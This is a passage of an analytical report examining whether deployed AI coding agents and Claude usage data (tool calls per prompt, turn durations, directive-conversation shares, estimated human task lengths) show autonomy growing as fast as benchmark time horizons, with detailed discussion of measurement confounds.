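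The figure of ten actions per prompt is an average over all seven months, so it doesn't show a growth rate. The kind of work changed in this data too. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average task also rose.

This figure and the internal ones measure different things, so they don't show that Claude Code went from 10 actions to 21 and back to 10. The internal study averaged the longest run in each transcript, while the later one averaged the actions that follow each prompt. A session with four runs of 2, 5, 12 and 21 tool calls has an average of 10 and a maximum of 21, so both figures could describe the same session.

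The average run and the longest run can also grow at different rates. Sohail and colleagues found that Copilot did most of its work before the first human comment and later requests were mostly small. If developers stopped sending those small requests, the average run would get longer while the longest run stayed the same.

Members of the public also vary widely in how well they know the subject they are working on. Sessions that Claude rated as novice had about five actions per prompt, compared with 12 in expert sessions, so an influx of novices could lower the public average.

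The study also leaves out some of the most independent use. Anthropic excluded sessions that ran from a single command without conversation, and Claude Code running inside other companies' coding programs or automated systems. Anthropic describes this non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. If people are moving their longest jobs to it, a count based on conversations will miss much of the growth in autonomy.

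### Session data from outside Anthropic

SWE-chat comes closest to an independent series. Its sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool called Entire and published the records with their code. The first release, in April 2026, contained more than 63,000 prompts and 355,000 tool calls, or about 5.6 calls per prompt. By September, Baumann and colleagues had collected 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 8.7 per prompt. The September totals include the April data, and without it the average is about 9.9 calls per prompt.

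Taken at face value, these ratios imply a doubling every six to eight months, compared with about four months for time horizons. They are weak evidence, though, because the sample changed so much. The number of software projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. A change in the mix of agents could by itself raise or lower the number of calls per prompt, because people use different agents in very different ways. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 public sessions and found a median of five user messages per session with Claude Code, eight with OpenCode and one with Codex.

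Baumann and colleagues tracked how often users intervened and found little change from January to September 2026. Across the whole collection, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. If turns now contain more tool calls, a constant interruption rate per turn means fewer interruptions per action. But the rates show no trend towards users objecting less often to the agent's work.

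The share of code that agents write grew much faster. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. Such sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The odds that a session was vibe coding therefore rose at least fourfold in seven months or less. That means they doubled every three and a half months or faster, which is as fast as time horizons. The February figure is an unreliable baseline because Entire launched publicly only on 10 February, and the company's own project still supplies about 16% of all sessions.

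Users can also leave all the coding to an agent and still direct it closely. In vibe coding sessions, they objected to the agent's work about as often as in other sessions, and they wrote more prompt text for each line of code they kept.

Other large collections show how many actions agents take, but not how that number has changed over time. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, all from June 2026. The average session had 6.1 turns and 43.6 tool calls, or about seven calls per turn. This is close to the figures for Claude Code and SWE-chat, so around ten actions per prompt seems normal for agents that people use interactively.

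Agents that work in the background take many more actions between human inputs than interactive ones. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agents, dating from May 2025 to September 2026. In each session, the agent works alone on one request before it opens or updates a pull request. Sessions averaged 45.6 tool calls, more than four times the figure for interactive Claude Code. People could therefore give agents much more independence by switching from interactive to background agents, even if the average for each type stayed flat. There is no sign of such a switch on this platform, where sessions fell from about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 to about 840 in September.

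Richards and colleagues reported the average number of tool calls only for the whole period, but their logs would allow a monthly count over 17 months, nearly all from one agent, Copilot. That series would have far more than two data points and would come from outside the companies that build the models, though the tasks and the underlying models would still have changed during that time.

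## Running times of deployed agents

Timing an agent avoids having to decide what counts as one action. Anthropic has timed individual turns in Claude Code, while OpenAI has added up the hours Codex works for each user in a day. Only the turn times resemble a time horizon, because a daily total also rises when someone runs more agents at once, even if no agent works for longer.

### The longest turns in Claude Code

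According to Anthropic, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A typical session has about four turns, so a turn this long would occur roughly once in 250 sessions.

The longest turns grew by a factor of 1.8 in a little over three months, which implies a doubling time of about four months. The best guess for the doubling time of benchmark time horizons over the same period is also four months, with a range of three and a half to six. The longest turns therefore grew about as fast as capability until early January.

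The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, varying only between 40 and 55, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The measured growth was confined to roughly the longest 1% of turns, though an influx of inexperienced users may have held the other figures down.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes when Anthropic published the study in February. Measured from late September to mid-February, the doubling time is about six months. It is hard to say whether the January peak or mid-February is the better endpoint. The peak came just after the holidays, when people may have been giving Claude Code hobby projects that allowed it more freedom than their jobs did. If so, four months is too short. But the number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, which could have lowered the later reading and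 made six months too long. According to *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, from the newsletter Latent Space, the chart shows a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so the decline may have been brief.

The chart plots a seven-day rolling average, which gives far more data points than the two-point comparisons available for tool calls, but the average less than doubles over the period shown. A steady gain of about six minutes a month would fit the reported endpoints as well as exponential growth does.

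Anthropic also notes that the rise was smooth across model releases. If capability alone determined how long Claude worked, running times should have jumped with each new model. The company infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. That is plausible, but the smoothness is weak evidence for it, because users do not all switch to a new model on the same day, and a rolling average would blur a jump even if they did.

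### How speed changes the clock

Because faster models and subagents shorten turns, the work in a turn can grow while its duration stays the same. Suppose an agent's turn in September lasts six minutes, with four spent writing code and two running tests. In January its user asks for a job twice as large, which at the old speed would take eight minutes of writing and four of testing. The new model writes twice as fast, and two subagents each run half of the tests at the same time. Writing now takes four minutes and testing two, so the turn again lasts six minutes, and a chart of turn durations would not show that the work had doubled.

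Growth rates need a similar correction, though its true size is unknown. If agents became twice as fast every year, a four-month doubling time for the length of the longest turns would mean that the human-only time of the work in them doubled every three months. A flat median turn length would mean that the human-only time of the work in a typical turn doubled every twelve months.

The correction is probably larger for short turns than for long ones, because a faster model shortens only the time spent generating text. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their own work between September 2025 and June 2026. A request, roughly what this report calls a turn, took 4.3 minutes on average. The model accounted for about 41% of total request time and running tools for about 60%, with a little overlap.

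Anthropic offers a Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast as the standard version. At that speed, the average request in the TraceLab logs would take about 3.2 minutes, only a quarter less than before. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median tool time was 0.3 seconds. A 38-second request spent almost entirely on generation would shrink to about 15 seconds, but a request with 14 minutes of generation and 34 minutes of tool use, roughly the 99th percentile of each, would shrink only from 48 minutes to 40.

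Faster models could therefore have hidden more growth in delegated work at the median than among the longest turns. Some of the contrast in Anthropic's data may come from measuring turns by elapsed time rather than from a difference in how much more work people delegated.

Long turns can also contain a lot of waiting. In the TraceLab logs, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of the time spent on tools. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night when Claude Code agents built 11 features for a phone app, one after another. The run lasted 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of it. After some changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features. This is one developer's project, but it shows that running time can be a poor measure of the amount of work, because delays such as a slow test suite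 lengthen a turn without giving the agent more to do.

Waiting for permission also lengthens turns, so they can get shorter when users enable auto-approve. Zhu and colleagues found that about 19% of the time between a Codex tool call and its result was not spent running the tool. They suspect that approvals explain some of the longest delays.

Questions and interruptions also affect how long turns last. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which splits complex tasks into several shorter turns. Users gave slow, hanging or excessive work as the reason for about 17% of their interruptions, so they might let a faster model finish some turns they would otherwise have cut short.

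Timing whole sessions would not solve these problems, because a longer session may just mean that its user was slower to reply. People leave sessions open for hours or days, and in the TraceLab logs the wait for the next human message took up 92% of session time. Even when Zhu and colleagues counted at most an hour of each wait, the figure was 64%. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input.

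### Daily running time in Codex

OpenAI's figures cover a later period and measure each user's daily total. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up the active time of all the Codex turns that a user started on a given day. It includes pauses of up to 30 minutes, such as waiting for a test to finish, and removes longer ones, which usually meant that Codex was waiting for the user. It also excludes people who did not use Codex that day and jobs run from batch scripts. Overlapping turns count separately, so a user can accumulate more than 24 hours in a day.

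Among OpenAI's staff, the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours a day by June 2026, nearly 88% more than on 7 April, so it must have started at about 38 hours. If the later reading dates from 11 June, the end of the period studied, the increase took 65 days, which implies a doubling every 2.3 months. That is faster than time horizons, which doubled about every four months in the first half of 2026 by the best available estimate.

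The median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Johnston and colleagues report that running time grew by a larger proportion at lower percentiles than at the 99th, but by fewer hours. In Claude Code, by contrast, only the longest turns grew.

Part of the reason is probably that many employees were just starting to rely on Codex. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of the text that staff generated with OpenAI's tools rose from about 20% in early April to about 75% within a month, with ChatGPT producing the rest. The running-time comparison starts in the same weeks, so it includes this rapid switch from ChatGPT to Codex. An employee who moves small jobs from ChatGPT to Codex adds to Codex's running time, even if none of the jobs gets longer.

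Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile rose by about 50% for individual accounts and 25% for business accounts. Johnston and colleagues say the increases happened during their sample period but give no separate start date. If the increases also began on 7 April, the doubling times are 3.7 months for individual accounts and 6.6 months for business accounts. If they began at the start of January, the doubling times are about nine and 16 months. The 99th percentile for individual accounts may therefore have grown as fast as time horizons, but for business accounts it grew more slowly on either assumption.

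| Measure | Period | Change | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 99.9th percentile of turns | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 | Under 25 to over 45 minutes | About 4 months |
| Same, including the decline | Late September 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Under 25 to about 42 minutes | About 6 months |
| Claude Code, median turn | Same months | 40 to 55 seconds, no trend | None |
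| Codex daily total, OpenAI staff, 99th percentile | 7 April to June 2026 | About 38 to 71 hours | 2.3 months |
| Codex daily total, individual users, 99th percentile | To June 2026, start date uncertain | Up about 50% | 3.7 months if from 7 April |
| Codex daily total, business users, 99th percentile | To June 2026, start date uncertain | Up about 25% | 6.6 months if from 7 April |

The percentiles in the table also refer to different things. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Code is the level reached by one turn in a thousand, regardless of who started it, while the 99th percentile for Codex is the level reached by one active user in a hundred on a particular day. A user could reach that level through one extremely long turn or many ordinary ones.

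### More agents at once

Seventy-one hours of work in a day requires an average of about three agents running around the clock, or seven running only during a ten-hour working day. The total is the number of turns multiplied by their average length, and the published figures do not separate the two. An employee who went from 76 half-hour turns a day to 142 would match the reported increase from 38 hours to 71 almost exactly, without any turn getting longer.

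Running several agents at once is normal at OpenAI but not among outside users. Johnston and colleagues recorded the largest number of agents each user ran at once during the week before 11 June, counting turns in different threads that overlapped by more than 30 seconds. Among OpenAI's staff, 10.7% never ran more than one agent at a time, compared with 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of business users. At some point that week, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at once, while most of the outside users who ran more than one peaked at two.

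These figures cover a single week, so they do not show how fast concurrency grew. However, they make it unlikely that longer turns alone explain the 2.3-month doubling time among staff. If the number of agents an employee ran at once grew by half between April and June, for example, other factors would have increased the total by a factor of only 1.25, which implies a doubling every 6.6 months. Even that growth could come from keeping agents busy for more of the day with a succession of short jobs.

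Parallel work still matters for autonomy, because it leaves less human attention for each agent. A person who spends a full ten-hour day supervising 71 hours of agent work has at most about eight and a half minutes for each agent-hour. With 38 hours of agent work, they would have nearly 16 minutes. But a time horizon measures the length of a single task, and many short tasks are not equivalent to one long task. Growth in the daily total is therefore better evidence of looser supervision of each agent than of greater trust in agents to do longer jobs.

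### Later figures from the AI companies

Total running time continued to grow quickly over the summer of 2026. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its staff, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Even if the ratio of agent to human work was already close to one at the start of June, it doubled every month and a half, more than twice as fast as time horizons.

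The ratio adjusts for staff growth, but it does not separate longer runs from more frequent or more parallel ones. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers ran four or more agents at the same time, counting the subagents that other agents launched. Agents also did not always complete long tasks without interruption. More than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

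Spending on agents has grown even faster. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the researchers' usage at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Spending can rise without any change in running time, for example if agents use a more expensive model or generate more text per hour, so it is a poor measure of how long or how often agents run.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio covers the whole company, while OpenAI's covers only research, so the difference between them does not show that autonomy grew faster at Anthropic.

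### Measurements from outside the AI companies

Most turns were also short in TraceLab's independent logs. Their median of 38 seconds is close to Anthropic's 40 to 55 seconds, even though the logs include Codex and run until June 2026. Long turns were much more common among TraceLab users than among Claude Code users in general. One TraceLab request in a hundred lasted at least 44 minutes, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted about that long in early 2026. Zhu and colleagues pooled all the months, so their durations don't show whether turns got longer over time.

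Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* comes closest to continuing Anthropic's series. Jellyfish, which sells software that measures the productivity of engineering teams, used Claude Code telemetry from its customers. The median turn duration was one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. The formula adds one minute to every duration, so one minute is the minimum possible result and the median cannot show whether typical turns got longer.

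The two series are not comparable, so the difference between 42 minutes in February and 94 in the spring does not show that the longest turns doubled. Jellyfish's customers are companies, whereas Anthropic included everyone who used Claude Code interactively. Jellyfish also did not separate interactive use from automated runs. Its longest turns included one in which an agent spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build and test process, and another in which an agent only checked on something every ten minutes.

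Jellyfish's own data show little sustained growth. Over about two months, the 99.9th percentile of turn length for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between roughly 70 and 100 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.7, the figure started lower in mid-March, rose above 150 minutes as people began to use the model, and settled near 90 by late April. If the longest turns had continued to double every four months, they would have grown by about 40% in two months, from 85 minutes to 120, for example.

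The brief spike also weakens the argument that new models do not cause jumps in running time. Jellyfish Research suggests that people test what a new model can do and then settle into a stable range. Two months is too short to show that growth had stopped, and a daily 99.9th percentile is based on very few turns. Still, the four-month doubling time from late 2025 seems not to have continued through the spring, at least among these companies.

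## The share of conversations in which people hand over whole tasks

Data on tool calls and running times come mostly from coding agents. The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, covers all kinds of work, from fixing software to homework and business letters. It tracks the share of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, that are directive, meaning that the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. This share therefore reflects the habits of a much broader public, though in many of these conversations Claude only writes an answer.

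### How the Index sorts conversations

Until early 2026, each report drew on about one week of use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of one million conversations from 4 to 11 August 2025, excluding those Anthropic had flagged as possible safety violations. Because the sample was drawn from conversations rather than people, someone who starts ten a day counts ten times as much as someone who starts one.

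Claude then assigns each transcript to one of five types, and the researchers see only the totals. Anthropic groups the types into automation, where the user mainly wants a task done, and augmentation, where the user works or learns with Claude's help.

| Type | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth |
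| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task and the user sends feedback as needed |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude work on the task together |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks for information or an explanation |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks for feedback on their own work |

A request to translate a document is directive, and asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual is a feedback loop. Both count as automation. If the person rewrites a paragraph of the email between requests, the conversation probably becomes task iteration, which counts as augmentation. The difference between a feedback loop and task iteration is small, so a slight change in how the model classifies them would change the measured share. In November 2025, 3.0% of conversations fit none of the types.

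The Index also covers Anthropic's API, which companies and developers use to build Claude into their own software. Each API record is a single prompt and reply, because the data doesn't link requests to each other. Some of these records come from the middle of a long job. An agent that sends 100 requests while carrying out one instruction adds 100 records, whereas a long chat on Claude.ai counts once.

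### A rise and a reversal

The table gives the published shares. The first reading includes some conversations from December 2024.

| Sample | Directive, Claude.ai | Automation, Claude.ai | Automation, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | – |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | About 32% (estimate) | 44% | Sharply lower |

Directive conversations made up an estimated 32% of all conversations in February, the same as in November. *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job* (Urwin, 2026) gives directive shares of 29.4% for people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 38.1% for newer users, so the overall share must lie between them. *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (Business Data Solutions, 2026), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's March report, puts automation at 44% of all conversations and feedback loops at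 about 12% in both groups. Subtracting feedback loops from automation leaves about 32% for directive conversations.

The odds that a conversation was directive rose from 0.37 in January 2025 to 0.64 in August, a rate at which they would double about every nine months. By November the odds had fallen to 0.47, which lengthens the doubling time since January to about 29 months. Including the February estimate lengthens it to about three years.

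Sampling error is tiny with a million conversations, but the shares are rounded to whole percentages, so the January and November figures are consistent with any doubling time from 24 to 36 months. A bigger problem is that a doubling time describes steady growth, whereas this share rose and then fell. The 29-month figure summarises the net change over ten months and is a poor basis for a forecast.

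Even the nine-month doubling time is long compared with that of benchmark time horizons, which doubled every three to four and a half months between February and August 2025. If the odds of a conversation being directive had doubled every four months from January, 55% of conversations would have been directive in August and about 78% the following February. The actual share was too far below 100% for that limit to explain the slower growth. Whether measured as a share or as odds, directive use fell between August and November while time horizons grew.

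Appel and colleagues offered two explanations for the rise up to August. Better models may get more tasks right at the first attempt, so users need fewer follow-ups, or users may have become more confident about handing over whole tasks. Neither explains the reversal well, because models did not get worse that autumn and users seem unlikely to have suddenly lost that much confidence.

In its January report, Anthropic (2026) suggests that new features may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. These included file creation, memory across conversations, and Skills, which let users customise how Claude carries out a workflow. For example, someone who used to copy a draft out of the chat and leave might now stay to adjust a finished file. Most of the increase in augmentation came from task iteration, and little came from people asking for explanations, which fits Anthropic's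 suggestion.

Anthropic still sees an underlying trend towards automation, because the share was higher in November than in January, and it concludes that the August spike exaggerated the speed of the change. That interpretation is reasonable but depends heavily on the first data point. The three latest data points alone show a fall followed by a plateau.

API use is much more automated than chat. In November, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai. Automation, which also includes feedback loops, made up about three-quarters of API records, close to the 77% recorded in August.

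The API's automation share fell sharply by February, according to the March report from Anthropic (2026). By then Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic. Claude Code splits coding work into many small requests, and the classifier may label a request from the middle of a job as part of a back-and-forth, even if the agent has been working alone. If that is what happened, the automation share fell partly because more people were using agents. Anthropic does not offer this explanation, but the possibility makes the API series a weak guide to how independently agents work.

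### What can move the share without a change in trust

Anthropic sorted the March 2025 data with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the August data with Sonnet 4 and the November data with Sonnet 4.5. When Appel and colleagues reran the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7, the share of automation was 45% instead of 49%. With the lower figure, the odds of automation would double every 30 months, measured from January, instead of every 15. If the whole four-point drop came from directive conversations, their August share would be 35% and their odds would double about every 13 months instead of every nine.

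This four-point difference is as large as the decline in automation from August to November, when the classifier changed again. If Sonnet 4.5 sorts conversations much as Sonnet 3.7 did, automation was about 45% in both months and there was no reversal. Anthropic says that switching classifiers tends to have modest effects, but even a modest error in the level can account for most of the measured change over three months. Rerunning the November sample with Sonnet 4 would show how much of the reversal was real.

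Coding work has also been moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code and the API. If users move the jobs they are most willing to delegate, the directive share in chat falls even if they delegate as much as before, or more. Suppose 39 of 100 conversations are directive, and ten of those move to Claude Code. Of the 90 that remain, 29 are directive, or 32%. The share has dropped by as much as it did between August and November, although nobody has become more cautious.

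The migration of coding work was probably too small to have this effect. Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, fell from about 37% of Claude.ai conversations in August to 34% in November. If departures alone caused this fall, four to five of every hundred conversations left. Even if all of them had been directive, the directive share would have dropped only to about 36%. Anthropic also found the return to augmentation across many kinds of work, so coding cannot explain all of it. The migration matters more over longer periods, because by February the share of these tasks was 18% lower on Claude.ai than in August and 14% higher in the API.

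The mix of users also affects the share. Newer users are more directive than experienced ones, so a wave of sign-ups raises the share without anyone changing their habits. The February sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which Anthropic says brought in many first-time users. But the gap between newer and experienced users is only 8.7 percentage points. If newer users' part of all conversations grew from 40% to 60%, the overall share would rise by less than two points. A seven-point fall would require about four-fifths of all conversations to shift from newer users to experienced ones.

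Experienced users were more likely to go back and forth with Claude, which is surprising if directive use is a sign of trust. Anthropic had expected them to automate more. They also brought tasks that required more education, which may take more discussion. The comparison does not follow the same people over time, and it leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up, so it cannot show that people become less directive as they gain experience. Appel and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries. People automated less where Claude use per head was higher, even when the analysis adjusted for the kinds of tasks they did.

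A one-week sample can also fall in an unusual week. In many countries, August falls in the summer holidays and November in term time. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on their break. The August sample covered free and Pro accounts, while the November sample also included the more expensive Max subscription. Some of the August activity in Utah looked like coordinated abuse and was far more directive than average, although Appel and colleagues believe that it did not drive their results.

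In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the weekly samples with continuous ones, which should make unusual weeks easier to spot. In mid-April, for example, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a weekly sample drawn then would have made them look like a major use of Claude. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

The new method also means the June report's figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because the report combines chat with Cowork, a product that offers some of Claude Code's abilities to non-developers. People use Cowork for longer, agent-like jobs, so its growth could raise the combined directive share even if chat users did nothing differently. The June report did not update the overall share, and in mid-November Anthropic's public data page for the Index still listed 26 June as its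 last update.

### Handing over a task and leaving the decisions to Claude

A directive conversation does not necessarily give Claude much autonomy. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. The user hands over the whole task, but the original text determines most of what Claude writes. Claude can also make most of the decisions in a conversation that is not directive. For example, a user might spend an afternoon commenting on successive versions of an app while Claude chooses its structure, layout and code libraries.

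The directive share also does not measure the size of the task. If users go from handing over five-minute jobs to handing over five-hour jobs, the share stays the same, while a time horizon would grow sixtyfold over the same range. The share measures how often people delegate in a particular style, which is only one part of what growing time horizons would lead one to expect.

Since the November 2025 sample, Claude has therefore also rated how far the user leaves decisions to it, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Anthropic tested its new classifiers against a human researcher's judgements on a small set of transcripts and describes them as accurate in direction but not exact. Software development and help with everyday personal tasks both scored about 3.5, close to the overall average, so categories of work that differ greatly in difficulty can have nearly the same score.

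The ratings confirm that directive use and autonomy are separate. In November, API records were twice as likely as Claude.ai conversations to be directive, but Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. In February, newer users were much more directive than experienced ones, yet Business Data Solutions lists average autonomy ratings of 3.42 and 3.40 for the two groups. The directive share could therefore rise while the average autonomy of conversations stays almost unchanged.

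Differences between products are larger. In the June data, Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the gap for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points. About a third of the overall difference arose because people use Claude Code to make different things, such as apps, which leave more choices open than translations do. The rest arose because they delegated more when making the same things. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

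Model choice explains only part of this gap. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model in the comparison, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among Sonnet conversations, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. The comparison does not quite establish that, because people may open Claude Code when they intend to hand over a job and choose chat when they want to talk it through. Since autonomy differed between products even within the same class of model, changes in the average do not depend on better models alone.

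The gap between products is also much larger than the change over time. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the average rating on Claude.ai rose from 3.38 in November 2025 to 3.41 in February 2026. With a million conversations in each sample, even this small difference is statistically significant, but it could come from slightly different tasks or users. For example, the February prompts required somewhat less education to understand, so people may have been giving Claude a little more freedom on simpler work.

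If a tenth of all conversations moved from chat to Claude Code and took on its average rating, the overall average would rise by about 0.04 points, more than the Claude.ai average rose in those three months. A series for Claude.ai alone would not include this increase, because the conversations that moved would drop out of the sample. A series covering all products would include it, but would need consistent weights as the products' popularity changed.

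No such series exists yet. The November and February ratings for Claude.ai are comparable with each other, but two readings three months apart cannot establish a trend. The June ratings are not comparable with them, because they combine chat with Cowork and come from continuous sampling. A longer series could show whether people were leaving more decisions to Claude, and whether that change was speeding up or slowing down. But it would have no doubling time, so it could not show whether the change matched the growth of time horizons.

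## How long the delegated work would take a person

Estimates of how long the delegated work would take a person are the most directly comparable to time horizons, because METR also measures task length by how long a person would take. Tool calls, running times and conversation types all need some conversion first. Unlike running times, these estimates also don't need to be corrected for faster models.

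Usage records don't perfectly match benchmark time horizons. Nobody times people on the recorded requests, so a language model reads each one and estimates how long it would take a person. Most of the records also show only what people asked for, while a time horizon depends on what the agent completed.

### Longer requests in Codex

Johnston and colleagues studied requests from a random 0.1% of people with individual Codex accounts who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. They asked gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate how many minutes of hands-on work each request would take an experienced person without AI. They told it to leave out waiting, approvals, software builds and the agent's own running time. For each month, they then counted the users who had sent at least one request above a given estimated length.

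In December 2025, 35.4% of users sent at least one request for work that would take a person more than an hour, and 2.1% sent one for work that would take more than eight hours. By May 2026, these shares had risen to 70.2% and 25.6%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) also reports that 80.6% of users sent a request for more than 30 minutes of work in May. The table's other values are estimates from a log-normal curve (the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve) drawn through each month's one-hour and eight-hour figures. For 30 minutes in May, the curve gives 82%, close to the published 80.6%.

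| Longest request in the month | December 2025 | May 2026 | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 minutes | About 57% (from curve) | 80.6% | 1.4-fold |
| Over 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% | 2-fold |
| Over 4 hours | About 7% (from curve) | About 40% (from curve) | Nearly 6-fold |
| Over 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% | 12-fold |

The paper's abstract describes the increase in the last row as nearly tenfold since the start of the year, which implies a slightly higher share in January than in December. The data for February and March are incomplete, but that does not affect a comparison of December with May.

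The share of users with a request of more than eight hours rose twelvefold in five months. That is a doubling every 1.4 months, about three times as fast as the recent growth of time horizons. The share with a request of more than an hour only doubled over the same five months. Using odds instead of shares, the doubling times still differ, at 1.2 months for the eight-hour threshold and 2.4 months for the one-hour threshold. A comparison with time horizons needs the doubling time of the requests' length, which none of these figures measures.

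### Why twelve times as many users does not mean tasks twelve times as long

A user needs only one request above a threshold to be counted, so people who send more requests are more likely to be counted. Suppose 1% of all requests exceed eight hours. A user who sends n requests in a month then has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of sending at least one that long, which is 3% for 3 requests and 26% for 30. If every user went from 3 requests a month to 30, the share of users with a request over eight hours would rise by almost as much as it did in Codex, without any request getting longer.

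The one-hour figures rule out this simple version. If each user sent 3 requests in December, about 14% of requests must have exceeded an hour to give the published 35.4% of users who sent at least one that long. At the same rate, with 30 requests each, 99% of users would have sent one by May, but only 70.2% did.

An uneven increase in requests fits much better. If half the users still sent 3 requests in May while the other half sent about 95, with the same mix of lengths as in December, about 68% of users would have exceeded one hour and 26% eight hours. That would require the average number of requests per user to rise sixteenfold in five months, so heavier use is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could still account for a good part of the increase in these shares. Estimating how much would require the lengths of individual requests in December, which Johnston and colleagues reported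 only for May.

Even if the number of requests stayed constant, the share above a high threshold would grow faster than the length of the requests. Suppose request lengths follow a log-normal curve with a median of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of two doublings, so that about two-thirds of requests take between 4 minutes and an hour. Eight hours is five doublings, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the median, and 0.6% of requests exceed it. If every request becomes twice as long, 2.3% exceed eight hours, almost four times as many, and if every request becomes four times as long, 6.7% do, about 11 times as many. The size of the effect depends on the assumed shape and spread, but the effect occurs whenever the threshold lies far out in the tail of a similar curve.

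A more useful estimate, from the curves behind the table, is that the median user's longest request would take a person about 38 minutes in December and about two and a half hours in May. That is a fourfold increase in five months, or a doubling every two and a half months. Benchmark time horizons would grow about 2.2-fold over the same period at the rate for models since 2023.

This estimate still includes the effect of heavier use, because the longest of 30 requests tends to be longer than the longest of 3. If users sent more requests in May than in December, the typical request grew less than fourfold. Codex requests may well have grown as fast as time horizons, and may have grown faster, but the published shares aren't enough to confirm either.

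The mix of users also changed. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between the start of January and the start of June, and grew fastest among non-developers. Newcomers who try Codex once or twice would lower the shares. But someone who cannot program may ask for a whole app where a developer would ask for one function, which would raise the shares even if nobody trusted agents more than before.

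### Errors in the time estimates

To check gpt-5-mini's estimates, Johnston and colleagues gave it 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that records how quickly people solve each problem. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. They were usually longer than the fastest solvers' times, partly because those solvers are exceptionally quick.

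The check suggests that the model can tell easy problems from hard ones. It is weaker evidence about eight-hour jobs, because Codeforces problems are short and self-contained. Real requests often depend on code or documents that the person already knows, and the time needed varies greatly with how well they know them. OpenAI calls the thresholds directional rather than exact.

As with METR's time horizons, if every estimate were off by the same factor, the growth rate of length would not change. But the growth in the share of users who request a job above a given length would. If the estimates are twice the true times, jobs that take more than eight hours are those the model estimates at more than 16, and the share of users requesting one grew about thirtyfold on the fitted curves. If the estimates are half the true times, those jobs are the ones estimated at more than four hours, and the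 share grew about sixfold.

Random errors matter too, because the study uses each person's longest request. Suppose the model mistakes one short request in 200 for a job of more than eight hours. Someone who sends 5 short requests has a 2.5% chance of counting as a user with a very long task, and someone who sends 50 has a 22% chance. Heavier use would therefore raise the measured share of such users even if nobody delegated a day's work. Checking the longest estimates against human judgement would show how common such mistakes are.

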